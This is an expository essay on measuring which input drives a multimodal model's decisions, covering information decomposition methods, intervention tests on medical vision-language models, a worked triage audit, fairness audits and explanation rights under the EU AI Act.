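Some researchers have applied the same four categories to causes. SURD, from Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán (2024), in *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components*, works from observations alone. For two sources, it splits the uncertainty about a later event into five parts:

H(Y) = R + U1 + U2 + S + leak

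For each value of the target, SURD ranks the information from each source and from the pair, and classifies each increase along the ranking as redundant, unique or synergistic. With two sources, this gives the same atoms as I_min. SURD attributes the remaining uncertainty, called the leak, to unobserved variables. The method assumes that causes don't come after their effects and that the statistics are stable over time. A follow-up, *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery* (2025), restates these definitions.

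Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues report that SURD, unlike any of the four competing methods, found links consistent with how each system works in all 17 of their test cases. In one test, where two variables are identical, SURD finds mostly redundant causality from them to a third. For the moderation system, it would likewise find 1 bit of redundant causality from the image and the text, although the system never reads the text.

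If the analyst had recorded only the texts and the answers, SURD would report the text as the unique cause of every decision, with a leak of zero. The leak wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it measures how unpredictable the answer is, and the text predicts the answer perfectly.

Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues prefer observation because interventions can be expensive, unethical or impossible, and can push a system out of its natural state. Most of these reasons don't apply to a model that anyone can rerun with a different input. But changing the input can still push the model out of its natural state, which is the same objection raised in the question about the absent dog.

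In *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, Jansma (2025) argues that a causal measure has to use interventions. Jansma first measures the effect of an input, or a group of inputs, as the largest change in the average output from setting it to different values. The redundant part is the smaller of the two inputs' effects, and the rest follows by subtraction, as in the minimum rule. In the moderation example, setting the image can change the output by 1 and setting the text can't change it at all, so all the causal power is unique to the image, even if the inputs always match in the data.

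These results still depend on the population of posts. If each feature independently appears in a share p of posts, OR has a redundant effect of 1 − p and a synergistic effect of p, and for AND the two values are swapped. OR's causal power is therefore 90% redundant when p is 0.1, because adding either feature will usually get a post flagged, but 90% synergistic when p is 0.9, because clearing a post usually requires removing both.

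The method also has the minimum rule's faults. Suppose the output is the average of the two inputs. Each input can change it by 0.5 and both together by 1, so the method attributes half of the total change to redundancy and half to synergy, although the inputs don't interact. Jansma acknowledges that critics have found the underlying rule too simple.

The method gave sensible results on a language model that rates sentiment, using phrases added to openings such as "this movie is". "Horribly bad" had a strong redundant effect, "not bad" had a strong synergistic one, and most of the effect of "really bad" was unique to "bad".

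*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (Yang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) draws all inputs independently and with equal probability. It counts each input's mutual information with the target as unique information, and any further information the inputs provide together as synergy. For AND, this gives 0.311 bits of unique information for each input and 0.189 bits of synergy.

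They argue that redundancy vanishes because the inputs are independent. That follows only if independent inputs can't be redundant, which Harder and colleagues dispute. The assumption is a serious drawback for explaining decisions, because the method gives OR the same values as AND and so can't represent cases where either input alone would be enough.

Yang and colleagues applied their method to a neural network that predicts ozone levels at monitoring stations in Hangzhou 12 hours ahead. They stress that the results describe the network, and that treating them as causes in the atmosphere would require a strong assumption. For example, the network's inputs left out emissions, which could affect several stations at once.

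### Four ways to change one input

The simplest intervention on a multimodal model is to remove an input, usually by replacing it with a blank. If the answer changes, either the model relied on something in the input or the blank disturbed the model. Xiu and colleagues use calibrated noise instead, which can reduce this disturbance, but no user would send that input either.

Shuffling, which Fang and colleagues used on sound and video, replaces one input with one from another example. This avoids blanks and noise, but the new input often contradicts the one that stays. When it does, a changed answer shows that the model follows the new input in a conflict. The model may reach its answer differently when the inputs agree.

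Counterfactual editing changes one detail of a post and leaves the rest alone, for example by deleting a threat from the text. It supports the most specific conclusion, that this change to this post would have changed the decision. It also shows the post's author what mattered.

All four methods fail in the same way when two inputs are each enough to produce the decision, as under OR. Changing either one alone doesn't change the decision, so the system appears to have ignored both.

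Changing the inputs together as well as separately avoids giving a backup input a value of zero. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) corrupts different combinations of video, sound and text, and calculates Shapley values from the accuracy of each of ten models. Text had the highest value for every model. However, a Shapley value can't show whether an input was a backup or a necessary part of a combination.

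*Which Modality Decides?* also changes the inputs together, and its baseline uses edits that change the decision. Under OR, the search for these edits has to remove both features to clear a post, so the three scores correctly indicate a backup.

AND is harder for this method, because removing one feature is enough to clear the post. The search favours small changes, so it may edit only one input. If it removes only the weapon, the text is the same in all four runs, so the image gets all the credit even though the decision depended on both. Averaging over several edited versions helps only if some of them change the text.

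### When either input would have been enough

The most familiar test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without the supposed cause. When the OR system flags a post with a weapon and a threat, it would also have flagged the post if only one of them had been present. By this test, neither feature caused the decision, which can't be right. Philosophers call such outcomes overdetermined, and Harder and colleagues note that these outcomes are also a problem for measures of causal information flow.

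Theories of actual causation, which deal with the causes of a particular event, handle this by relaxing the test. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's 2005 definition lets the analyst change certain other facts before applying it. Without the threat, the outcome would depend on the weapon, so the weapon is a cause. The threat is a cause by the same reasoning. A later version by Halpern instead treats the two features together as the cause and each one as part of it.

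Under the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, a factor is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. With OR, the weapon and the threat are each sufficient alone, so both are causes.

Halpern and Hana Chockler's measure of a factor's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the factor became decisive. Each feature has a responsibility of 1 under AND, where it is already decisive, and ½ under OR, where one other fact has to change first. Shapley values with a baseline of zero are ½ in both cases.

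The text that the system never reads isn't a cause under any of these accounts, because no change to the image would make the text affect the decision. For the NESS test, "sufficient" has to mean sufficient under the system's rule, because in the data a threat is always enough to predict a flag. These accounts therefore distinguish redundant use from redundant information, which the atoms for matching inputs can't do.

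Systems with identical outputs can differ in what causes their decisions. Suppose a system checks the image first and reads the text only if it finds no weapon. It gives the same answers as any other OR system, but when a post contains both a weapon and a threat, it never reads the threat. Most people would say that only the weapon caused the decision. An analyst would have to intervene inside the model to discover this, as the attention knockout on LLaVA did.

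### Tests with planted causes

Researchers can check an attribution method by building a model whose decisions have a known cause. *Which Modality Decides?* does this with images of coloured digits and texts that contain a number chosen independently of the digit. One classifier learned to report only the digit in the image, and another only the number in the text. The table shows how often each method identified the right input on 100 cases per classifier, averaged over three runs.

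| Method | Image-only classifier | Text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | 100% | 100% |
| InterSHAP | 100% | 100% |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7% | 40.0% |
| Input times gradient | 94.3% | 12.0% |
| EAGLE | 67.7% | 93.7% |
| MultiViz | 57.3% | 100% |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0% | 97.0% |

The two methods with perfect scores treat each input as a whole. For the others, the researchers added up scores for parts of the image and text where necessary, and the totals often favoured one kind of input whatever the classifier did. MM-SHAP attributed the decision to the text in 72% of cases where only the image mattered. This is strong evidence against using such totals to decide which input drove an answer.

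The researchers also trained classifiers to rely on shortcuts. In 2% of the digit images, a small mark in the corner indicated a zero. In 6% of the chest X-ray studies, a hospital marker indicated an abnormal result. They then tested whether they could use unusual attributions to identify the decisions that followed a shortcut, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counterfactual edits scored 0.987 on the digits and 1.000 on the X-rays, InterSHAP scored 0.985 and 1.000, and MM-SHAP scored 0.438 and 0.360. The samples were small, with at most 15 digit cases and 10 X-ray cases in each group.

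The edits also showed what the shortcut was, which InterSHAP's scores can't do. In one case, a classifier labeled a 7 as a 0 because of the mark, and removing the mark changed the answer to 7.

However, these tests leave out inputs that agree. The digits and numbers were independent, and the shortcut tests used only decisions where the classifier followed the shortcut despite contrary evidence. Amit and colleagues also tested their score on known rules, including one where the output copies the second input and ignores the first. But they used independent inputs and processed them to remove any remaining dependence. With identical inputs, their score would have been undefined, because it would have been 0 divided by 0.

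Researchers could easily test the missing case by training two classifiers on posts whose two inputs always match. One would have its text input disconnected, and the other would flag a post if either input gave it a reason to. A good attribution method should give the text no credit in the first classifier and identify it as a backup in the second. A decomposition of the recorded inputs and answers would fail because it would give the same result for both.

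## What can an auditor conclude about which input drove a decision?

Suppose a hospital's triage model uses a scan and a referral note to mark each patient as urgent or routine. An auditor who asks what drives its decisions could mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Evidence that can't |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use the scan at all? | Changing the scan while the note stays the same | Accuracy, confidence, or how well the scan alone predicts the answers |
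| Does the note carry something the scan doesn't? | More information about the answers in the note alone than in the scan alone, or unique information under a named measure | Ablation and Shapley values, which mix unique information with synergy |
| Do the answers need both? | Negative co-information, or, for one patient, four runs with each input kept or replaced | Synergy from the minimum rule alone, or high accuracy on a task that seems to need both |
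| Would this patient's result have changed without the note? | Running this case again with a stated replacement | Any average over patients |

If an answer changes when only the scan changes, the model uses the scan. If no answer changes, the model may have ignored the scan or found the same information in the note.

Recorded answers can sometimes settle the question too. If a model ignores the scan, the scan adds no information about its answers once the note is known, so I(scan;Y|note) must be zero. A value above zero therefore shows that the scan affects some decisions, whichever redundancy measure the auditor prefers. This works only if Y is the model's own answer and the data contain the whole note. If the auditor groups the notes in a way that loses the patients' ages, the scan may seem to add information just because it reveals age. A value of zero doesn't show that the model ignores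 the scan, because the value is also zero when the model uses a scan that only duplicates information in the note.

### Tests with a missing or different image

In the most thorough recent test, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) evaluated eight open systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For questions about whether a finding was present, they kept the question the same and replaced the X-ray with another patient's, once where the correct answer stayed the same and once where it reversed. A model that bases its answer on whether the X-ray shows the finding should change its answer only when the correct answer reverses.

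| System | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers that changed, same finding | Correct answers that changed, opposite finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

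LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral changed its answer about equally often whether or not the new X-ray changed the finding, so the image affected its answers but not in a useful way. The top three models used the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray showed the opposite finding.

Accuracy would not have revealed any of this. The text-only model beat two models that had the image. On a subset where every finding was present, so that answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%, it scored 91.8%, higher than any model that used the image.

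A model's confidence doesn't help an auditor tell whether it relied on the image either. The models that used the image were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the region that radiologists had marked. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested how firmly a model held its answers to 60 Italian medical exam questions. The model abandoned its answer when told of an invented consensus against it 94.4% of the time with the real image and 98.1% with a blank one, so its firmness was little guide to whether it had the real image. The earlier *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) selected 60 questions from the Italian exam because they required the image. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, a blank image lowered accuracy by more than 25% for GPT-4o but by less than 10% for three other models.

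The problem extends beyond medicine. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six benchmarks without the images or videos. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and often described images they hadn't been given. Some of that accuracy is luck. A model that gets 80% of four-option questions right with the image and guesses without it would still get 25% right, which is 31% of its usual accuracy.

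Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on a chest X-ray benchmark. It beat the leading multimodal models on new questions from the same benchmark, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that many of the questions can be answered from their wording alone. It doesn't show that the multimodal models ignore the images they receive, since the image and the wording may carry the same information. By contrast, two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases from Lotfinia and colleagues, and no system scored above 73%.

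The answer options can also contain clues to the correct answer. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) removed the image, the question or both from the models' input. The question helped the models more than the image did, but they also beat chance with only the answer options. An auditor who groups the question and the options together as "the text" could credit the question with information that was in the options.

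The result depends heavily on what replaces the real image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) uses four alternatives: a blank, scrambled pixels, no image, and a similar image chosen to be hard to tell apart from the real one. Lotfinia and colleagues' results show why one alternative isn't enough. With random noise or a photograph of a cat in place of the X-ray, the three multimodal models that used the image said "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding. With no image, Qwen3-VL said "yes" 30.5% of the time, and Gemma-4 refused to answer. "No" is a sensible answer to whether a cat photograph shows pneumonia, but it doesn't reveal what the model would infer from the question alone.

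### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. The triage model marks 19% of patients as urgent and always gives the same answer to the same inputs. An auditor estimates these values, in bits:

I(scan;Y) = 0.40

I(note;Y) = 0.55

I(scan,note;Y) = 0.70

An auditor can check the total against the entropy of the model's answers. If the answers contain no randomness, the inputs together determine them, so the joint information must equal that entropy. A 19% chance of "urgent" has an entropy of 0.70 bits, which matches the total.

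The co-information is 0.40 + 0.55 − 0.70 = 0.25 bits. For any non-negative measure, R must lie between 0.25 and 0.40 bits. The table shows both limits, with invented results for two measures between them.

| Measure | R | Note-unique | Scan-unique | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible R | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| I_dep | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| BROJA | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Minimum rule | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

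The auditor can report that the note contributed unique information, because every non-negative measure assigns it at least 0.15 bits. The same claim about the scan fails under the minimum rule. The auditor also cannot say that the model gains anything from combining the note and the scan, since synergy could be zero.

Under every measure, the scan still adds 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15 bits once the note is known. The measures differ only in whether this counts as unique information or synergy. If the data contain the full notes, the auditor can therefore say that the model uses the scan in at least some cases.

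The claim about the note depends on a difference of 0.15 bits between two estimates. If the note's figure is 0.08 bits too high and the scan's is 0.08 bits too low, the scan is the more informative input and the claim no longer holds under every measure. The auditor should therefore report a confidence interval for the difference.

Next, the auditor pairs scans and notes at random and runs the model again. Suppose the scan alone now provides 0.10 bits, the note alone 0.45 and the two together 0.62. The scan predicted the answers much better for real patients, probably because referral notes often describe what the scan shows. The co-information is now −0.07, so every non-negative measure gives at least 0.07 bits of synergy. This shows that the model combines its inputs for these pairs, which the original data couldn't establish. Shuffling among patients of similar age with similar complaints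 would avoid most pairs that make no medical sense.

A statistical test for interaction wouldn't be a safe substitute. Van Santen and colleagues describe a standard test of whether pairwise relationships between variables are enough to explain the data, but they point out that these relationships fully determine AND when the inputs are independent and evenly split. The test would therefore detect no three-way interaction in the AND moderation system.

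### Unique information in fairness audits

Fairness audits already use unique information, but the variables have different roles. The target is a protected attribute, such as gender. The two sources are the model's decision and the features that an employer may legitimately rely on even if they produce a disparity. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) calls these critical features and gives the example of a weightlifting test for firefighters. The unique information in the decision is the information about gender that it contains and the critical features do not. The "business necessity" defence in US employment law makes a similar distinction.

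Conditional mutual information can make a fair model look unfair, though it seems like a simpler choice. *A Review of Partial Information Decomposition in Algorithmic Fairness and Explainability* (Dutta and Hamman, 2023) gives an example in which ability is 0 or 1 and a biased coding test adds a point for one of two groups. The employer ignores the test and hires on ability, judged from samples of code. Group membership has no effect on who gets hired. But an applicant with a score of 1 has either the ability or the bonus, not both, so the hiring decision reveals the group. Half of all applicants have this score, which makes the conditional mutual information 0.5 bits. The decision alone reveals nothing about the group, so the unique information is zero and the 0.5 bits are synergy.

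The method depends on someone correctly listing the critical features. Adding a feature to the list can never raise the unique information, which is zero if every feature is listed. A company could therefore pass the audit by listing enough features as critical.

Unique information can miss discrimination that cancels out in the totals. Dutta and colleagues describe a job advertisement shown only to men with strong coding skills and women with weak ones. If half of the men and half of the women have strong skills, the same proportion of each sees the advertisement, so knowing whether someone saw it doesn't help predict their gender. The unique information about gender is therefore zero, even though skilled women never see the advertisement.

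Dutta and colleagues prove that no measure based only on the recorded data can satisfy all six of their requirements. Their proof uses two companies that each record gender and a critical test score, both coded 0 or 1, and decide by the exclusive-or of the two. At one company, the score is the applicant's skill, so gender affects the decision. At the other, the score is the exclusive-or of skill and gender, so gender's effects cancel and the decision depends only on skill. If skill is independent of gender and both are evenly split, the records look identical, so any measure based on them must give both companies the same result.

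The decision rule is also the same at both companies, so running the model with different inputs wouldn't help. An auditor would need to know how the test scores were produced. Dutta and colleagues propose a measure that uses this causal knowledge, and they demonstrate it on simulated data where they know the causes. In practice, they expect auditors to rely on weaker measures such as unique information.

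One method for training fairer models approximates unique information with a formula equivalent to the minimum rule. Its unfairness penalty is therefore zero whenever the critical features contain at least as much information about the protected attribute as the decision does, even if the information is different.

The equations also show why common fairness tests conflict. Here the sources are the decision and the true outcome, and the target is the protected attribute. Statistical parity requires the decision to contain no information about the attribute, so R and the decision's unique information must both be zero. Equalised odds requires the decision to add no information about the attribute once the outcome is known, so the decision's unique information and S must both be zero. Predictive parity requires the outcome's unique information and S to be zero. *A Unified View of Group Fairness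 Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) points out that at least one of these tests must fail if the decision and outcome together contain any information about the attribute.

### What the law requires for a single decision

Suppose the triage model marks one patient as urgent. It still does so when the auditor replaces only the scan or only the note with one from a healthy patient, but it marks the patient as routine when the auditor replaces both. For this patient, either input alone was enough for an urgent rating, which the averages in the audit can't show.

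Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), requires an organisation that bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems to explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The requirement applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

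The right covers systems in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The annex includes systems for hiring, credit assessment and emergency patient triage. The right does not cover medical software that is high-risk only because it is a regulated product.

*Article 86* was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act shortly before then. According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

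Article 86 of the AI Act, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter from the main obligations for high-risk systems, so postponing those obligations doesn't necessarily postpone that right. In the timetable from Abreu Advogados' *digital omnibus regulation on ai the key amendments to the ai act*, the Act's remaining provisions apply from 2 August 2026, so organisations may have to start explaining decisions before December 2027.

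In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has for decades required lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them they can ask for reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these adverse-action notices to state the principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

An averaged decomposition could support a general description of a system's role, such as "the model uses both the scan and the note", but it can't identify the main elements of one decision or the principal reasons for one rejection. A pointwise decomposition describes an individual case, but its values still depend on the population. Rerunning the case with different inputs comes closer to explaining the decision. Even then, "the note decided it" would probably be too vague, because the person affected needs to know what in the note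 mattered. An auditor can find this out by editing specific details of the note.

### How a developer could flatter a system

A developer could use the same three mutual informations from the worked audit to support several favorable claims, depending on the redundancy measure and the result they choose to report. Under the minimum rule, 21% of the model's information comes from combining the scan and the note, which the developer could present as sophisticated reasoning. The same rule makes 57% of the information redundant, which they could present as a reliable backup. With the lowest possible redundancy, the scan has 0.15 bits of unique information, which they could use to justify the cost of an extra scanner.

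As a safeguard, Van Santen and colleagues suggest choosing the end of the range least favourable to the claim. That means using the lowest possible redundancy for claims of redundancy or synergy, and the minimum rule for claims of unique information. None of the three advertisements would fully pass this test. The model would have 36% redundancy, no guaranteed synergy and no guaranteed unique information from the scan.

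A mask that makes the model look better is harder to detect. Suppose the developer replaces the scan with noise to measure what the note provides alone, and the triage model always answers "routine", as the chest X-ray models always answered "no". The note then seems to provide 0 bits instead of 0.55. With the other two figures unchanged, the equations give 0.40 bits of unique information for the scan, 0.30 bits of synergy and nothing else. Every non-negative measure would agree, so showing the range wouldn't expose the error. Comparing the model's answers would expose it, because the model marks 19% of patients as urgent with both inputs but none when noise replaces the scan.

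Small changes to a prompt can have a similar effect. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse without images when told to guess than when simply asked the question. A developer who used the "guess" prompt as the baseline would make the image look more valuable. Raising Xiu and colleagues' threshold for treating all options as equally likely would tend to remove information from the single-input runs, and much of it would be counted as synergy instead.

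Errors can also come from the software. Van Santen and colleagues found that the BROJA solver in dit, a popular package, often stopped before reaching the correct answer. In three groups of random distributions, it was off by more than 0.001 bits in 24%, 26% and 65% of cases. The largest error was 0.21 bits, which is more than the width of the range in the worked audit. A developer who tried several solvers and published the result they liked best would be reporting a numerical error.

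The best protection is to fix the measure, mask and population before seeing any results. Lotfinia and colleagues did this for part of their study by setting the rule for classifying the models before they ran the swaps with the opposite finding.

### A reporting procedure

Van Santen and colleagues separate claims by the support they need. Some follow from the three mutual informations alone, some depend on the redundancy measure, and some require a statistical test. Claims about mechanism need assumptions from outside the data, such as that no hidden cause affects both inputs. An audit report that followed this advice and avoided the problems above would include these steps:

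1. **Name the sources, the target and the population.** Say whether the text includes the answer options, whether Y is the model's answer or the correct one, and which cases are missing.
2. **Give the three mutual informations before any atoms.** Include confidence intervals, and describe exactly what replaced each missing input. Check that the single-input runs give each answer about as often as the full model does.
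3. **Show the full range and at least two measures.** BROJA and I_dep are a sensible pair because both use more than the three mutual informations and they often disagree. If only the minimum rule gives synergy, say so.
4. **Test the estimator on planted data.** Use the same number of cases and groups as in the audit, with known rules such as AND, exclusive-or and an ignored input, and include random answers. By Van Santen and colleagues' formula, 500 cases of three variables with five levels each would make the co-information about 0.09 bits too low on average. Check also that BROJA's redundancy is never below the co-information, since this would mean that the solver had failed.
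5. **Repeat the analysis with shuffled inputs.** Shuffle among similar cases where possible, and report both sets of results, because they describe different populations.
6. **Explain single decisions by changing the inputs.** Replace each input separately and then both together, and report all four answers. Use more than one replacement, and if the explanation changes with the replacement, report that too.
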